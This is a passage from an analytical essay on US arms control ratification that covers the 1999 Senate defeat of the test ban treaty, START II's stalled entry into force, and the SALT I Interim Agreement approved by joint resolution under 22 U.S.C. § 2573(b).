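The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. It relied instead on stockpile stewardship, a programme costing about $4.5 billion a year in which scientists inspect ageing weapons, replace parts and simulate explosions on computers.

Kyl called this an unproven substitute. The programme would not be fully ready until at least 2010, the average weapon was already 15 years old, and the cost of an important laser facility had just risen by a third. He wanted scientists to check the simulations against real nuclear tests before the United States gave up testing, just as a company runs a new accounting system alongside the old one.

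Opponents also cited a 1987 laboratory report, which found that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. Kimball answers with a 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories. It found that nuclear tests revealed fewer than 1 per cent of the about 830 defects found in American weapons between 1958 and 1993. Scientists found the rest by taking weapons apart and inspecting them.

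These figures are compatible because one counts designs and the other counts individual defects. The 1996 study shows that inspectors can find most faults without testing, but it does not show that an untested repair will work. Supporters relied on the physicist Richard Garwin for that point. He told the Foreign Relations Committee that parts rebuilt to their original specifications would be as good as new.

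Both sides quoted the directors of the laboratories. Senator James Inhofe read out a statement by one of them, Paul Robinson, that giving up testing meant having "to live with uncertainty". Senator Carl Levin presented a joint statement in which Robinson and the other two directors said they were confident that a fully funded programme could maintain the weapons, although they could not guarantee it. These statements were consistent, because the directors saw a risk but thought it manageable. Opponents thought any such risk to the nuclear deterrent was too great.

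Some opponents also wanted to be able to build new weapons. Kyl said existing weapons could not threaten a Russian military site under nearly 1,000 feet of granite. Supporters saw a freeze on new designs as one of the treaty's main attractions. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, more than any other country, and a ban would make it harder for others to catch up.

Opponents replied that a ban would not stop a country from building a simple bomb, since South Africa had made six without testing any. Supporters agreed but said that warheads small enough to fit on a missile were much harder to develop without tests.

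### Did the treaty need an end date?

The treaty lasts indefinitely. Opponents said that no earlier President had sought a permanent ban on explosions of every size. Jimmy Carter, for example, had considered a ten-year ban that allowed tests of up to two kilotons. Clinton's negotiators at first wanted to allow very small tests and to have a chance to leave after ten years, but they gave up both demands.

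Any member can withdraw from the treaty if its "supreme national interests" require it. Henry Kissinger, a former Secretary of State, wrote to Helms that this right was more theoretical than practical, because governments are reluctant to abandon treaties.

The Democrats tried to make withdrawal easier. Their one amendment to the resolution of ratification included six safeguards and required the President to withdraw from the treaty if the United States needed tests to keep its weapons safe and reliable. Biden calculated that the six months' notice required for withdrawal would add little delay, since preparing a serious test would take 6 to 18 months anyway.

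Kyl answered that the ABM Treaty showed how politically hard it was to leave an agreement, even an outdated one. His example soon became weaker, because George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and it did so six months later.

### Substance or party politics?

Clinton called the result "partisan politics of the worst kind". Lott said senators had rejected a flawed treaty on its merits. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) could support either view. Only 4 of the 54 Republicans voted for the treaty, and no Democrat voted against it. Robert Byrd, a Democrat who had complained that the Senate lacked the time and information it needed, answered "present".

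Many senators had decided before they heard the evidence. If Kyl's count was right, opponents already had enough votes to defeat the treaty three weeks before the October hearings began. These early decisions were not necessarily partisan, since Kyl and Schlesinger had spent those weeks making a case about verification and reliability. Six former Secretaries of Defense shared their doubts, although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs at the time and four of his predecessors supported the treaty.

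Clinton, Lott and Helms already held the same posts in 1997, when the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention with 29 Republican votes. Hostility to Clinton therefore cannot fully explain the test ban treaty's defeat, although his impeachment had made relations worse by 1999.

The most revealing group is the 20 Republicans who asked for a delay and then voted no. Some of them were not opposed to a test ban in principle:

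- Ted Stevens said in the Congressional Record that a ban should remain the goal, but that stockpile stewardship might need another 5 to 15 years to prove itself.
- Slade Gorton wanted the next President to decide whether to make the case for the treaty.
- Chuck Hagel complained that senators were "trapped in a political swamp".
- Richard Lugar, a respected supporter of earlier arms treaties, called the process "abrupt and truncated". He also said that this treaty had "no teeth".

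If all 20 had eventually changed their minds, the treaty would have had 68 votes, one more than it needed. Supporters would have had to persuade 19 of them, or 18 if Byrd had also voted yes. Conditions and more hearings might have won over several, but hardly that many within a year.

The treaty probably lacked the votes mainly because of its substance. Party politics better explains why the Senate voted on it even though 62 senators preferred to wait. Helms and his allies wanted a recorded defeat, Lott held his party together on the motion to proceed, and the Democrats had given them the opportunity by agreeing to the schedule.

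### What rejection changed in law and practice

The treaty remained with the Senate after the vote. As the presiding officer had told Biden shortly beforehand, a rejected treaty goes back to the Foreign Relations Committee at the end of the Congress, just as an unfinished one does. The Senate has never voted on the test ban treaty again.

Helms had hoped that a clear rejection would free the United States from its duty as a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose. He warned that without a rejection, the ban would in effect already bind the country. Daschle answered that only the President could end that duty.

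The administration agreed with Daschle. On 18 October Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote to foreign leaders that the United States would keep to its obligations as a signatory. Lott and Helms objected, but past practice supported the administration. As Kimball points out, Carter continued to observe the purpose of SALT II without the Senate's consent, and he had the authority to do so.

Clinton also announced within hours of the vote that the halt to American testing would continue. George W. Bush, then running for President, opposed the treaty but supported the halt. The Senate's decision therefore did not immediately change what the United States did.

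### The other 43 countries

Senate approval would not have brought the treaty into force. The treaty lists 44 countries that had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations, and all of them must ratify it before it takes effect. By the time of the vote, 41 of them had signed and 26 had ratified, according to Senator Herb Kohl. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed.

John Chafee, one of the four Republicans who voted yes, saw this as a safeguard because he believed the United States would keep its right to test until countries such as North Korea and Iran had joined. But the United States would still have had to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it waited, and a nuclear test would have been hard to reconcile with that duty.

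At the end of 2025, 187 countries had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it. But only 35 of the 44 were among them:

| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Signed and ratified, then withdrew ratification | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Vladimir Putin said he wanted to match the position of the United States. Russia remains a signatory, and its government said it would not test unless the United States did so first.

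On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion in June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. China denied this. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring stations said they had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Kyl had predicted this kind of dispute in 1999, although it has arisen without the treaty's inspections, which can begin only once the treaty is in force. As of early 2026, the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992.

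### What defeat cost that delay had not

Supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention had been able to postpone their vote until they could win it. Supporters of the test ban gave up that option when they agreed to a fixed date that they could not change without Helms's permission.

While Helms was refusing to hold hearings, most senators had not taken a public position, and many knew little about the treaty. Supporters could still hope to persuade them with better evidence or new conditions. After the vote, 51 senators were on record against it, and any who later supported it would have had to explain the change. American diplomats, who had been able to tell other governments that Senate approval was pending, now had to explain a rejection.

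Supporters had predicted that defeat would encourage other countries to test, and Senator Barbara Boxer feared a nuclear "chain reaction". This did not happen. Russia ratified the treaty the following year, and neither India nor Pakistan has tested since 1998. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but it had refused to sign the treaty long before the Senate voted.

Postponement might not have saved the treaty either. Bush won the 2000 election and opposed it, so it would probably have waited until at least 2009. Barack Obama then promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he put New START first and never asked the Senate for another vote on the test ban. He might have struggled to win 67 votes even if the Senate had never rejected the treaty.

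## START II: approved by both legislatures and never in force

The Senate approved START II in January 1996 by 87 votes to 4, and the Duma approved it in April 2000 by 288 to 131, but the treaty never took effect. Between the two votes, the American and Russian governments changed the treaty's deadlines, and the Senate had to approve the change. Russia also refused to bring the treaty into force until the United States had ratified several agreements on missile defence.

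### What the treaty would have done

START II would have cut each country to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic warheads by 1 January 2003, with no more than 1,750 on submarines. START I, the 1991 treaty it built on, allowed 6,000 under its own counting rules.

START II also banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. *START II Nears Ratification, Implementation Still at Risk* (Cirincione and Wolfsthal, 2000) calls these missiles particularly destabilising because they are valuable and vulnerable. An attacker can destroy several warheads by hitting one missile, so in a crisis the owner has a reason to fire first.

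START II's ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads affected Russia more than the United States. Large land-based missiles were the core of Russia's nuclear forces, while the United States kept most of its warheads on submarines, where the treaty still allowed several per missile. A country could keep a land-based missile by reducing it to one warhead, but it could usually remove no more than four. American Minuteman missiles carried three warheads and could stay in service with one. Most of Russia's multiple-warhead missiles carried ten, so Russia would have had to destroy them. Russian critics calculated that the United States could store about 2,000 of the warheads it removed and later put them back.

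### Three years in the Senate

George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 January 1993. Bush sent it to the Senate twelve days later, in his last week as President. The Foreign Relations Committee held hearings that spring but then waited for START I to take effect.

The committee had a good reason to wait. START II relied on START I's inspections and could not enter into force before it. START I took effect only in December 1994, after Ukraine had agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. The Senate therefore had START II for almost two years before it could have taken effect.

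Hearings resumed in January 1995. Woolf (2006) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control* that an unrelated dispute over reorganising the State Department then held up the treaty for most of the year. The committee approved it unanimously on 12 December, and the full Senate voted six weeks later.

The Senate's resolution of ratification, which the Federation of American Scientists' *START II Treaty* reproduces, included two provisions that became important later:

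- Ratifying START II would not oblige the United States to accept any change to the ABM Treaty on missile defences, or any extension of it.
- The President should send the Senate any agreement that materially changed START II, "including the time frame for implementation".

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995) explains why senators wanted the condition on the ABM Treaty. Russian officials had implied that they would ratify START II only if the United States accepted their interpretation of the ABM Treaty, and the committee rejected any such link.

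### Why the Duma hesitated

Yeltsin did not submit START II to the Duma until June 1995, nearly two and a half years after signing it. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* describes what deputies disliked about the treaty.

Many objected to the cost. To keep 3,500 warheads after destroying its multiple-warhead missiles, Russia would need new single-warhead ones. Lev Rokhlin, a former chairman of the Duma's defence committee, estimated that it would need 500 to 700 of them, at a cost of $40 billion to $50 billion. Russia could not afford this, so its arsenal might fall to about 1,500 warheads while the United States kept 3,500.

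Yeltsin's ministers replied that Russia's missiles were ageing and its arsenal would shrink with or without the treaty, but that only START II would make the United States reduce its forces too. Many deputies accepted this but wanted deeper American cuts in a later treaty, START III. Sceptics feared that the United States would lose interest in START III once it had the advantages of START II.

Deputies also worried about American missile defences, which work better against a smaller arsenal. Yuriy Maslyukov, a Communist former deputy, warned that Russia might have as few as 300 warheads by 2010. Even a limited American defence could then cast doubt on Russia's ability to retaliate. Others objected to NATO's plans to admit countries in central and eastern Europe.

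Some of the resistance had little to do with the treaty. In April 1998 Yeltsin forced the Duma to accept Sergei Kiriyenko as Prime Minister, and many deputies responded by refusing to work on Yeltsin's other priorities. The organisers of a government briefing on START II that June expected more than 150 deputies, but fewer than 50 came.

### The 1997 agreements

Bill Clinton and Yeltsin tried to address the Duma's objections at a summit in Helsinki in March 1997. Their foreign ministers signed the resulting documents in New York on 26 September.

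A protocol to START II moved the final deadline from 1 January 2003 to 31 December 2007. Slow approval had made the extension necessary. The two governments had expected the treaty to take effect in 1993, leaving about ten years for the cuts, but fewer than six remained by the time of the summit. The extension also helped Russia financially, because many of the missiles it had to destroy would be due for retirement by 2007. At the summit, the two Presidents also agreed to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 warheads each in START III.

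The agreements on missile defence dealt with two gaps in the ABM Treaty. The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles but not against shorter-range ones, and it did not say exactly where the line between them lay. Under the new agreements:

- The treaty would not cover interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres per second, provided that their test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second and had a range of no more than 3,500 kilometres.
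- Neither country could test faster interceptors against targets above those limits. Each government would decide for itself whether the treaty covered such interceptors.

The Soviet Union, one of the ABM Treaty's two parties, also no longer existed. A memorandum named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as its successors and allowed the four countries one missile-defence site in total.

### Postponed over Iraq and Yugoslavia

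The Duma planned to debate START II in December 1998. The Communists first delayed the debate because the Duma did not yet have a draft law on funding Russia's nuclear forces. Then, on 16 December, the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq, and the Duma postponed the vote in protest.

Deputies resumed work on 16 March 1999, but within days a sex scandal involving Russia's Prosecutor General disrupted it again, according to *START II As A Victim Of Sexual Scandal In Moscow* (Pikayev 1999). The Duma's leaders nevertheless scheduled a debate for 2 April, then cancelled it after NATO started bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March. In December 1999 the Duma postponed the debate again, although the defence minister had appeared in person to ask for a vote (Nilsen 1999).

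Elections later that month weakened the Communists, and Yeltsin resigned on 31 December. His successor, Vladimir Putin, made the treaty a priority and won the Duma's approval on 14 April 2000. The Federation Council approved it five days later by 122 votes to 15. The Congressional Research Service partly attributes the approval to Putin's reputation for toughness, which fits the theory that hawkish leaders find it easier to win support for arms agreements.

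The longer ratification takes, the more likely it is that an unrelated crisis will delay it further. Such a crisis does the most damage when support is already weak. In March 2003 the Duma also postponed its vote on the Moscow Treaty, because the United States had begun military action against Iraq. Most deputies favoured that treaty, and they approved it two months later. START II had no reliable majority in 1998 or 1999, so each postponement gave its opponents more time.

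### The condition that blocked the treaty

The Duma approved START II together with the 1997 protocol and the missile-defence agreements. The Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification* gives the text of Russia's approval law. Under Article 9, Russia would exchange instruments of ratification only after the United States had ratified all the documents in this table:

| Document | Russian parliament | US Senate |
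|---|---|---|
| START II | Approved, April 2000 | Approved, January 1996 |
| Protocol extending the deadline to 2007 | Approved | Never received it |
| Memorandum on the Soviet Union's successors | Approved | Never received it |
| Two statements on which missile defences the ABM Treaty covers | Approved | Never received them |
| Agreement on sharing information about shorter-range defences | Approved | Never received it |

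Even if the Senate had approved the protocol on its own, Russia's condition would have remained unmet.

The law also gave Russia the right to leave START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. If the two countries had not concluded START III by the end of 2003, Russia's President would have to consult parliament about the treaty's future.

American opponents saw the conditions as a disguised rejection. The Heritage Foundation's *Accept No Russian Conditions to Start II Treaty* argues that attaching unacceptable conditions is one way to defeat a treaty, and that deputies sceptical of START II had asked for many of Russia's conditions. That may explain some of the votes, but Putin's government also wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty, so the conditions were not only an attempt to defeat START II.

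Both sides could find some support in the text of START II. Its preamble, reprinted in NTI's *START II*, mentions the two countries' undertakings under the ABM Treaty and a 1992 joint statement in which Bush and Yeltsin endorsed cooperation on missile defence.

### Why Clinton did not ask the Senate

The Clinton administration had hoped to conclude the missile-defence agreements without the Senate. A law that Clinton signed in October 1994 made this difficult. It provided that an agreement that would "substantively modify the ABM Treaty" could bind the United States only if the President made it as an Article II treaty.

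In November 1996 the White House told Congress that naming the Soviet Union's successors did not change the ABM Treaty's substance, and that Presidents had long settled such questions themselves. Spring (1997), in *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run on the ABM*, disagreed because the memorandum would turn a treaty between two countries into one between five, and only one of the four successors could have a defence site. Spring opposed the agreements, but these were real changes, and the White House's argument was hard to reconcile with the purpose of the 1994 law.

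Senators used other treaties as leverage to get Clinton to submit the missile-defence agreements. Bunn and Rhinelander (1997), in *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control*, explain that Clinton agreed to submit the statements on missile defence as part of a deal for a Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention. He promised to submit the memorandum on successors to win approval of an amendment to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The Senate approved both the convention and the amendment, but the missile-defence agreements now faced a vote that Clinton would probably lose.

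Many Republicans wanted the ABM Treaty to end so that the United States could build a nationwide missile defence. Jesse Helms argued that the treaty was no longer in effect unless the Senate approved the memorandum on successors, so a vote against the memorandum would have helped his case. The administration disagreed. It maintained in May 1998 that the treaty still bound both Washington and Moscow.

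Clinton had said he would submit the 1997 agreements after the Duma approved START II, but he held them back when it did. In April 2000, 25 Republican senators told him in a letter that they would vote against any agreement to modify the ABM Treaty. They were nine votes short of the 34 needed to block a treaty, and Cirincione and Wolfsthal thought the Senate was "all but certain" to reject the 1997 agreements.

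Bleek (2000), in *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved*, likewise attributes the delay largely to Helms's opposition. But Clinton was also negotiating with Putin over changes to the ABM Treaty that would allow a missile-defence site in Alaska. A wider deal might have given senators a reason to accept the 1997 agreements, or it might have replaced them, but the two Presidents did not reach one before Clinton left office in January 2001.

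### The end of START II

George W. Bush wanted to build missile defences that the ABM Treaty prohibited, so he had no reason to ask the Senate to approve agreements designed to preserve the treaty. He gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

The next day Russia declared that START II had no prospect of entering into force and that its duties as a signatory had ended. In the statement, included in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002), the Foreign Ministry complained that the United States "refused to ratify" START II. That was misleading, since the Senate had consented to the original treaty six years earlier, but the United States had never approved the 1997 documents. The Bush administration blamed Russia's conditions.

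Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, calls the announcement more symbolic than substantive. Three weeks earlier, Bush and Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads by 2012, fewer than START II allowed.

The main loss was the ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which the Moscow Treaty did not include. Woolf reports that by 2006 Russia planned to keep 138 of its ten-warhead SS-18 missiles until at least 2015. The United States had by then retired its 50 Peacekeepers, which also carried ten warheads each, though no treaty required it.

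### Who was responsible?

The Senate was not the main obstacle to the original treaty. It consented more than four years before the Duma did, and it spent much of the three years before its vote waiting for START I to enter into force. If the Duma had approved the 1993 text in 1996, the two governments could have exchanged instruments of ratification without another Senate vote.

The Duma was therefore mostly responsible for the delay up to April 2000. Yeltsin was partly responsible because he was slow to submit the treaty and then had a poor relationship with the deputies whose votes he needed. But the deputies had serious objections to its terms, and many would probably have rejected the 1993 text if he had forced a vote.

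After April 2000, the need for Senate consent in effect blocked START II, although the Senate never voted on the 1997 agreements. Clinton did not submit them because he expected the Senate to reject them. He had also made the problem harder by promising to submit the missile-defence agreements in return for votes on other treaties.

From January 2001 the main obstacle was Bush, because the Senate could not approve agreements that he refused to send. Even if the Senate had approved everything in the summer of 2000, START II might have been in force for only about two years. Putin had told the Duma that Russia would withdraw from it if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty, as it later did under Bush.

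### How two legislatures can block each other

A substantive amendment to a treaty normally needs the same approval as the original text. The new START II deadline was meant to win votes in the Duma, but it also required another two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which had already approved the treaty easily. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments avoided this problem with the INF Treaty by settling disagreements about inspections before the Senate voted.

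Linking one treaty to another is risky, but the linked treaty can still enter into force. Russia's parliament approved START I in November 1992 on the condition that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan first join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. The condition delayed START I for two years, but all three joined. The United States and Russia could offer Ukraine compensation and security assurances. Clinton had much less to offer senators who wanted the ABM Treaty to end, because the condition on START II required them to help preserve it.

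Legislatures may also wait for each other because whichever approves first gives up bargaining power. Bunn and Rhinelander warned in 1997 that the Duma and the Senate were creating a "logjam". Clinton was waiting for the Duma to approve START II before he sent the missile-defence agreements to the Senate, and Helms was holding back the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty until the Senate received those agreements.

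New START avoided this in 2010 and 2011. The Russian parliament completed its approval five weeks after the Senate's vote, and The Moscow Times' *START set to come into force within days* (2011) reported that the Federation Council was unanimous. The Duma had added statements in response to the Senate's, but according to Chernenko's *Strategic Arms Reduction Was Approved* (2011), neither government considered these legally binding. As a result, neither country had to return to its legislature before exchanging instruments of ratification.

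Bunn and Rhinelander note that authoritarian governments, like the Soviet Union's, usually win approval for treaties easily. An AI treaty would therefore be less likely to stall in China's legislature than START II was in the Duma. But if the United States and China amended the treaty after the Senate had approved it, it could need a second two-thirds vote in the Senate.

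## Executive agreements: arms limits approved without a two-thirds vote

In 1972 the United States accepted binding limits on its long-range nuclear missiles without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May. Nixon sent the ABM Treaty, which restricted missile defences, to the Senate as an Article II treaty. He sent the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers, to both houses of Congress for approval by ordinary majorities. Both agreements took effect on 3 October. No President since has asked Congress to approve a major arms limit this way, although US law still allows it.

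### Where the authority comes from

The President needs authority under American law to make an executive agreement. That authority can come from an earlier treaty, a statute or the President's own constitutional powers. Some agreements rely on more than one of these.

An earlier treaty can authorize executive agreements that fill in its details. The ABM Treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials would discuss compliance, and the negotiators left the arrangements for setting it up to a later agreement. The Senate did not need to vote again because it had already accepted the commission when it approved the treaty. This authority would not cover a new limit on weapons, since senators would not have consented to that limit by approving the original treaty.

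An executive agreement can cover much more if Congress supports it by statute, either by authorising it in advance or by approving it after the President has negotiated it. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) traces the practice to 1790, when Congress allowed the President to borrow abroad to pay off Revolutionary War debts. Congress has since used it for postal arrangements, trade, fisheries, cooperation on atomic energy and the annexation of Texas and Hawaii. An agreement that Congress has approved has the force of an Act of Congress.

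A sole executive agreement, which rests only on the President's own powers, has the narrowest legal support. Those powers include commanding the armed forces and conducting foreign relations, and Presidents have used them to end fighting, as in the 1898 armistice with Spain. But a sole executive agreement cannot appropriate money or, in general, override a statute. A President who promised another government to restrict American companies would usually need a law to enforce the promise.

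### The law on arms limits

The main legal barrier to limiting weapons by executive agreement is 22 U.S.C. § 2573(b). Congress passed the original version in 1961. The current text covers actions taken "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act". It bars any that would "obligate" the country to cut or cap its forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner". Such action is allowed only if the President acts through an Article II treaty or Congress authorises it through "further affirmative legislation".

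Congressional–executive agreements on arms are therefore lawful under § 2573(b), while significant sole executive agreements appear not to be. Mulligan notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes interpreted the word "treaty" in a statute to include executive agreements, but the exception for treaties in § 2573(b) cannot be read that way because it cites the exact clause of the Constitution. The rest of the provision's wording is much less clear.

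To "obligate" the United States is to bind it legally. In 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of the shorter-range American nuclear weapons in Europe and all of those on surface ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps. Bunn, the first general counsel of the US arms control agency, and Rhinelander conclude that this did not break the law, because neither leader took on a legal duty. On this reading, a President may dismantle thousands of warheads alone but may need Congress before making a binding promise to dismantle a few hundred. Political commitments are also outside the ban because they are not legally binding.

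Section 2573 does not define "armaments". A nearby provision, § 2576, requires agencies to tell the Secretary of State about their plans for armaments, and separately about other programmes involving "technology with potential military application". This suggests that Congress did not regard every technology with a military use as an armament, but it is weak evidence because the catch-all category also mentions weapons systems.

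Past practice supports a fairly narrow definition of an arms limit. In a 1994 executive agreement, the United States promised never again to use its reactors at Hanford and Savannah River to make plutonium for weapons, and Russia promised to convert two of its own reactors to civilian use. Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the agreement did not oblige either country to limit its arms, although it restricted a material needed to make more of them.

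Congress added the words "militarily significant" in 1994. The earlier version covered any binding limit on forces or armaments, so the amendment gave Presidents some freedom to agree on minor ones. Section 2573(b) sets no threshold for military significance, although in § 2576 Congress used costs, such as a total of more than $250 million, to decide which non-nuclear arms programmes agencies had to report. A promise to retire one obsolete type of missile might be too small to count, while a freeze on all long-range missiles surely would. For anything in between, the President's own lawyers would make the first judgement.

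The phrase "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act" may leave a larger gap. A President who makes a sole executive agreement acts under the Constitution, not an Act of Congress, so the ban arguably does not apply. Before 1994 the provision referred to "any other law", which could more easily include the Constitution. But Presidents also make Article II treaties under the Constitution, so Congress would have had no reason to exempt them if the ban covered only actions under statutes. Bunn and Rhinelander assume that the ban covers agreements no statute has authorised.

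Even then, a President could argue that Congress has no power to impose such a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) distinguishes between powers that the President may use until Congress restricts them and exclusive powers that Congress cannot restrict. The Supreme Court has described negotiating treaties as an exclusive power of the President. A President would find it much harder to claim an exclusive power to promise cuts in the armed forces, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and fund them.

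The courts do not appear to have settled any of these questions, and they might decline to. When senators challenged Jimmy Carter's decision to end a treaty with Taiwan, four Supreme Court justices said in 1979 that the dispute was a political question that judges should not decide. If a President ignored § 2573(b), Congress could probably respond most reliably by withholding the money or legislation needed to carry out the agreement.

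### The SALT I Interim Agreement

The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) gives the terms of the agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither country could start building new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, or convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The United States could have up to 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Each country would use its own satellites and other means to check the other's compliance. The agreement would last five years unless a fuller one replaced it sooner, and either side could leave on six months' notice.

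Secretary of State William Rogers explained the choice of form in a letter to Nixon on 10 June. The U.S. Department of State text describes the agreement as "limited in scope and time" and as temporary until the two countries negotiated a treaty with more complete limits. Rogers therefore recommended a joint resolution, which passes both houses and goes to the President for signature like any other law. The resolution would satisfy § 2573(b) as further legislation.

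| Step in 1972 | ABM Treaty | Interim Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 26 May | 26 May |
| Transmittal | 13 June | 13 June |
| Approval by the Foreign Relations Committee | 21 July | 21 July |
| House vote | Not needed | 18 August, 330–7 |
| Senate vote | 3 August, 88–2 | 14 September, 88–2 |
| House vote on the Senate's version | Not needed | 25 September, 308–4 |
| President's approval | 30 September | 30 September |
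| Entry into force | 3 October | 3 October |

Both agreements went to Congress on 13 June, according to the Nixon Library's list of messages. The committee approved unanimously, according to the U.S. Army history. The House passed its resolution easily, as Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* shows, but the Senate's was delayed on the floor.

Senator Henry Jackson objected to the higher Soviet limits. The administration told congressional committees that American advantages in multiple warheads, bombers, overseas bases and technology made up for the difference. According to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), Jackson answered that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers". He first proposed a threat to end the agreement if the Soviet Union built up its forces in certain ways, then dropped it for a milder amendment asking the President to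 seek a future treaty that did not hold American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The administration accepted Jackson's reasoning only after the committee had sent both agreements to the floor without reservations.

Senators could not agree on a time limit for debating the amendment, a "blockage" that Hugh Scott, the Republican leader, described in remarks held by the Ford Library. He and Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, planned to end the debate through cloture. The Senate voted for cloture on 14 September by 76 votes to 15, according to the U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions*.

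The Senate then adopted Jackson's amendment by 56 to 35. Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), an essay by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, dates this vote to 11 September, but Voteview's roll call, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*, gives a later date. The Senate approved the whole resolution the same day it adopted the amendment. The House had to vote again because the Senate's version differed from its own, and Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594* records that vote.

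Jackson's amendment did not change the agreement or legally bind Nixon. Krepon argues that it was meant to strengthen the American position in the next negotiations and to let Jackson judge the result. Few senators could oppose equality, but Jackson defined it in several ways during the debate. Sometimes he meant equal numbers of launchers, and sometimes he also considered bombers or the weight missiles could carry. He later decided that Carter's SALT II treaty failed the test.

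Congress also used the opening of the resolution, *Public Law 92-448* (1972), to endorse parts of a separate declaration in which Nixon and Brezhnev had promised to avoid military confrontations.

### What the route saved

Approving the Interim Agreement by joint resolution saved no time. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty 51 days after receiving it, while Congress took 104 days to approve the Interim Agreement. This probably delayed the treaty too, because Article VIII of the Interim Agreement required the two governments to exchange their notices of acceptance at the same time as their instruments of ratification for the ABM Treaty, which they could not have done if they had brought the treaty into force in August.

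The wait did little harm. The two delegations had agreed that, while approval was pending, neither country would do anything the agreements prohibited, so both governments got most of the practical benefit from the day of signing.

Nixon did not need the lower Senate threshold, either. Of the 90 senators voting, 88 supported the resolution, which required 46 votes; an Article II treaty would have required 60. Unlike a treaty, the resolution also needed a majority in the House. Nixon gave a political reason for involving both houses in his *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement* (1972), where he called the process "a cooperative venture" and welcomed the support of both parties.

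The lower requirement was also less of an advantage than it seemed. In 1972 cloture took two-thirds of the senators voting, or 61 of the 91 who voted on 14 September, so the leaders needed the same share of the Senate to end the delay as approving a treaty would have required.

Cloture now takes 60 votes when the Senate is full, so a joint resolution can pass with seven fewer supporters than a treaty needs. In the Senate that meets in January 2027, an agreement backed by all 56 Democrats would need four Republicans instead of 11. But opponents can also prolong debate on whether to take up a joint resolution, which they cannot do with a treaty. For some trade agreements, Congress has passed laws in advance that limit debate and forbid amendments, so a simple majority is enough. It could pass a similar law for an arms agreement, though that law might itself need 60 votes.

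SALT I is also weak evidence that a longer or stricter agreement could be approved this way. Rogers justified using an executive agreement by pointing to its short duration and narrow scope. It stopped the construction of new launchers but allowed both countries to modernise their missiles, and a treaty on missile defences accompanied it. Senators might have insisted on a two-thirds vote if Nixon had asked both houses to approve permanent cuts.

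### Binding agreements without any vote

The United States and the Soviet Union also made several binding agreements on nuclear and military risks that neither house of Congress voted on. These four took effect on the day of signature:

| Agreement | Year | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1963 | A direct communications link between Washington and Moscow |
| Accident measures | 1971 | Safeguards and warnings to prevent an accident from starting a nuclear war |
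| Incidents at sea | 1972 | Rules against harassment between naval ships and aircraft |
| Launch notification | 1988 | Advance notice of ballistic missile launches |

All four deal with communication or behaviour. None limits how many weapons a country may have or what kinds it may build, so none is close to what § 2573(b) bans. They also cost little, and each government benefited from the other's compliance without giving up any military strength. The two governments later expanded the hotline, also by executive agreement, in 1971 and 1984.

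In 1817 the United States and Britain agreed, through an exchange of notes, to limit their warships on the Great Lakes. President James Monroe laid the notes before the Senate nearly a year later, and two-thirds of the senators approved them, according to Justia's *Executive Agreements on the Sole Constitutional Authority of the President*. The agreement is therefore a poor precedent for a President who wants to limit weapons without the Senate's approval, although a law journal article quoted by the Justice Department lists it among agreements made that way.

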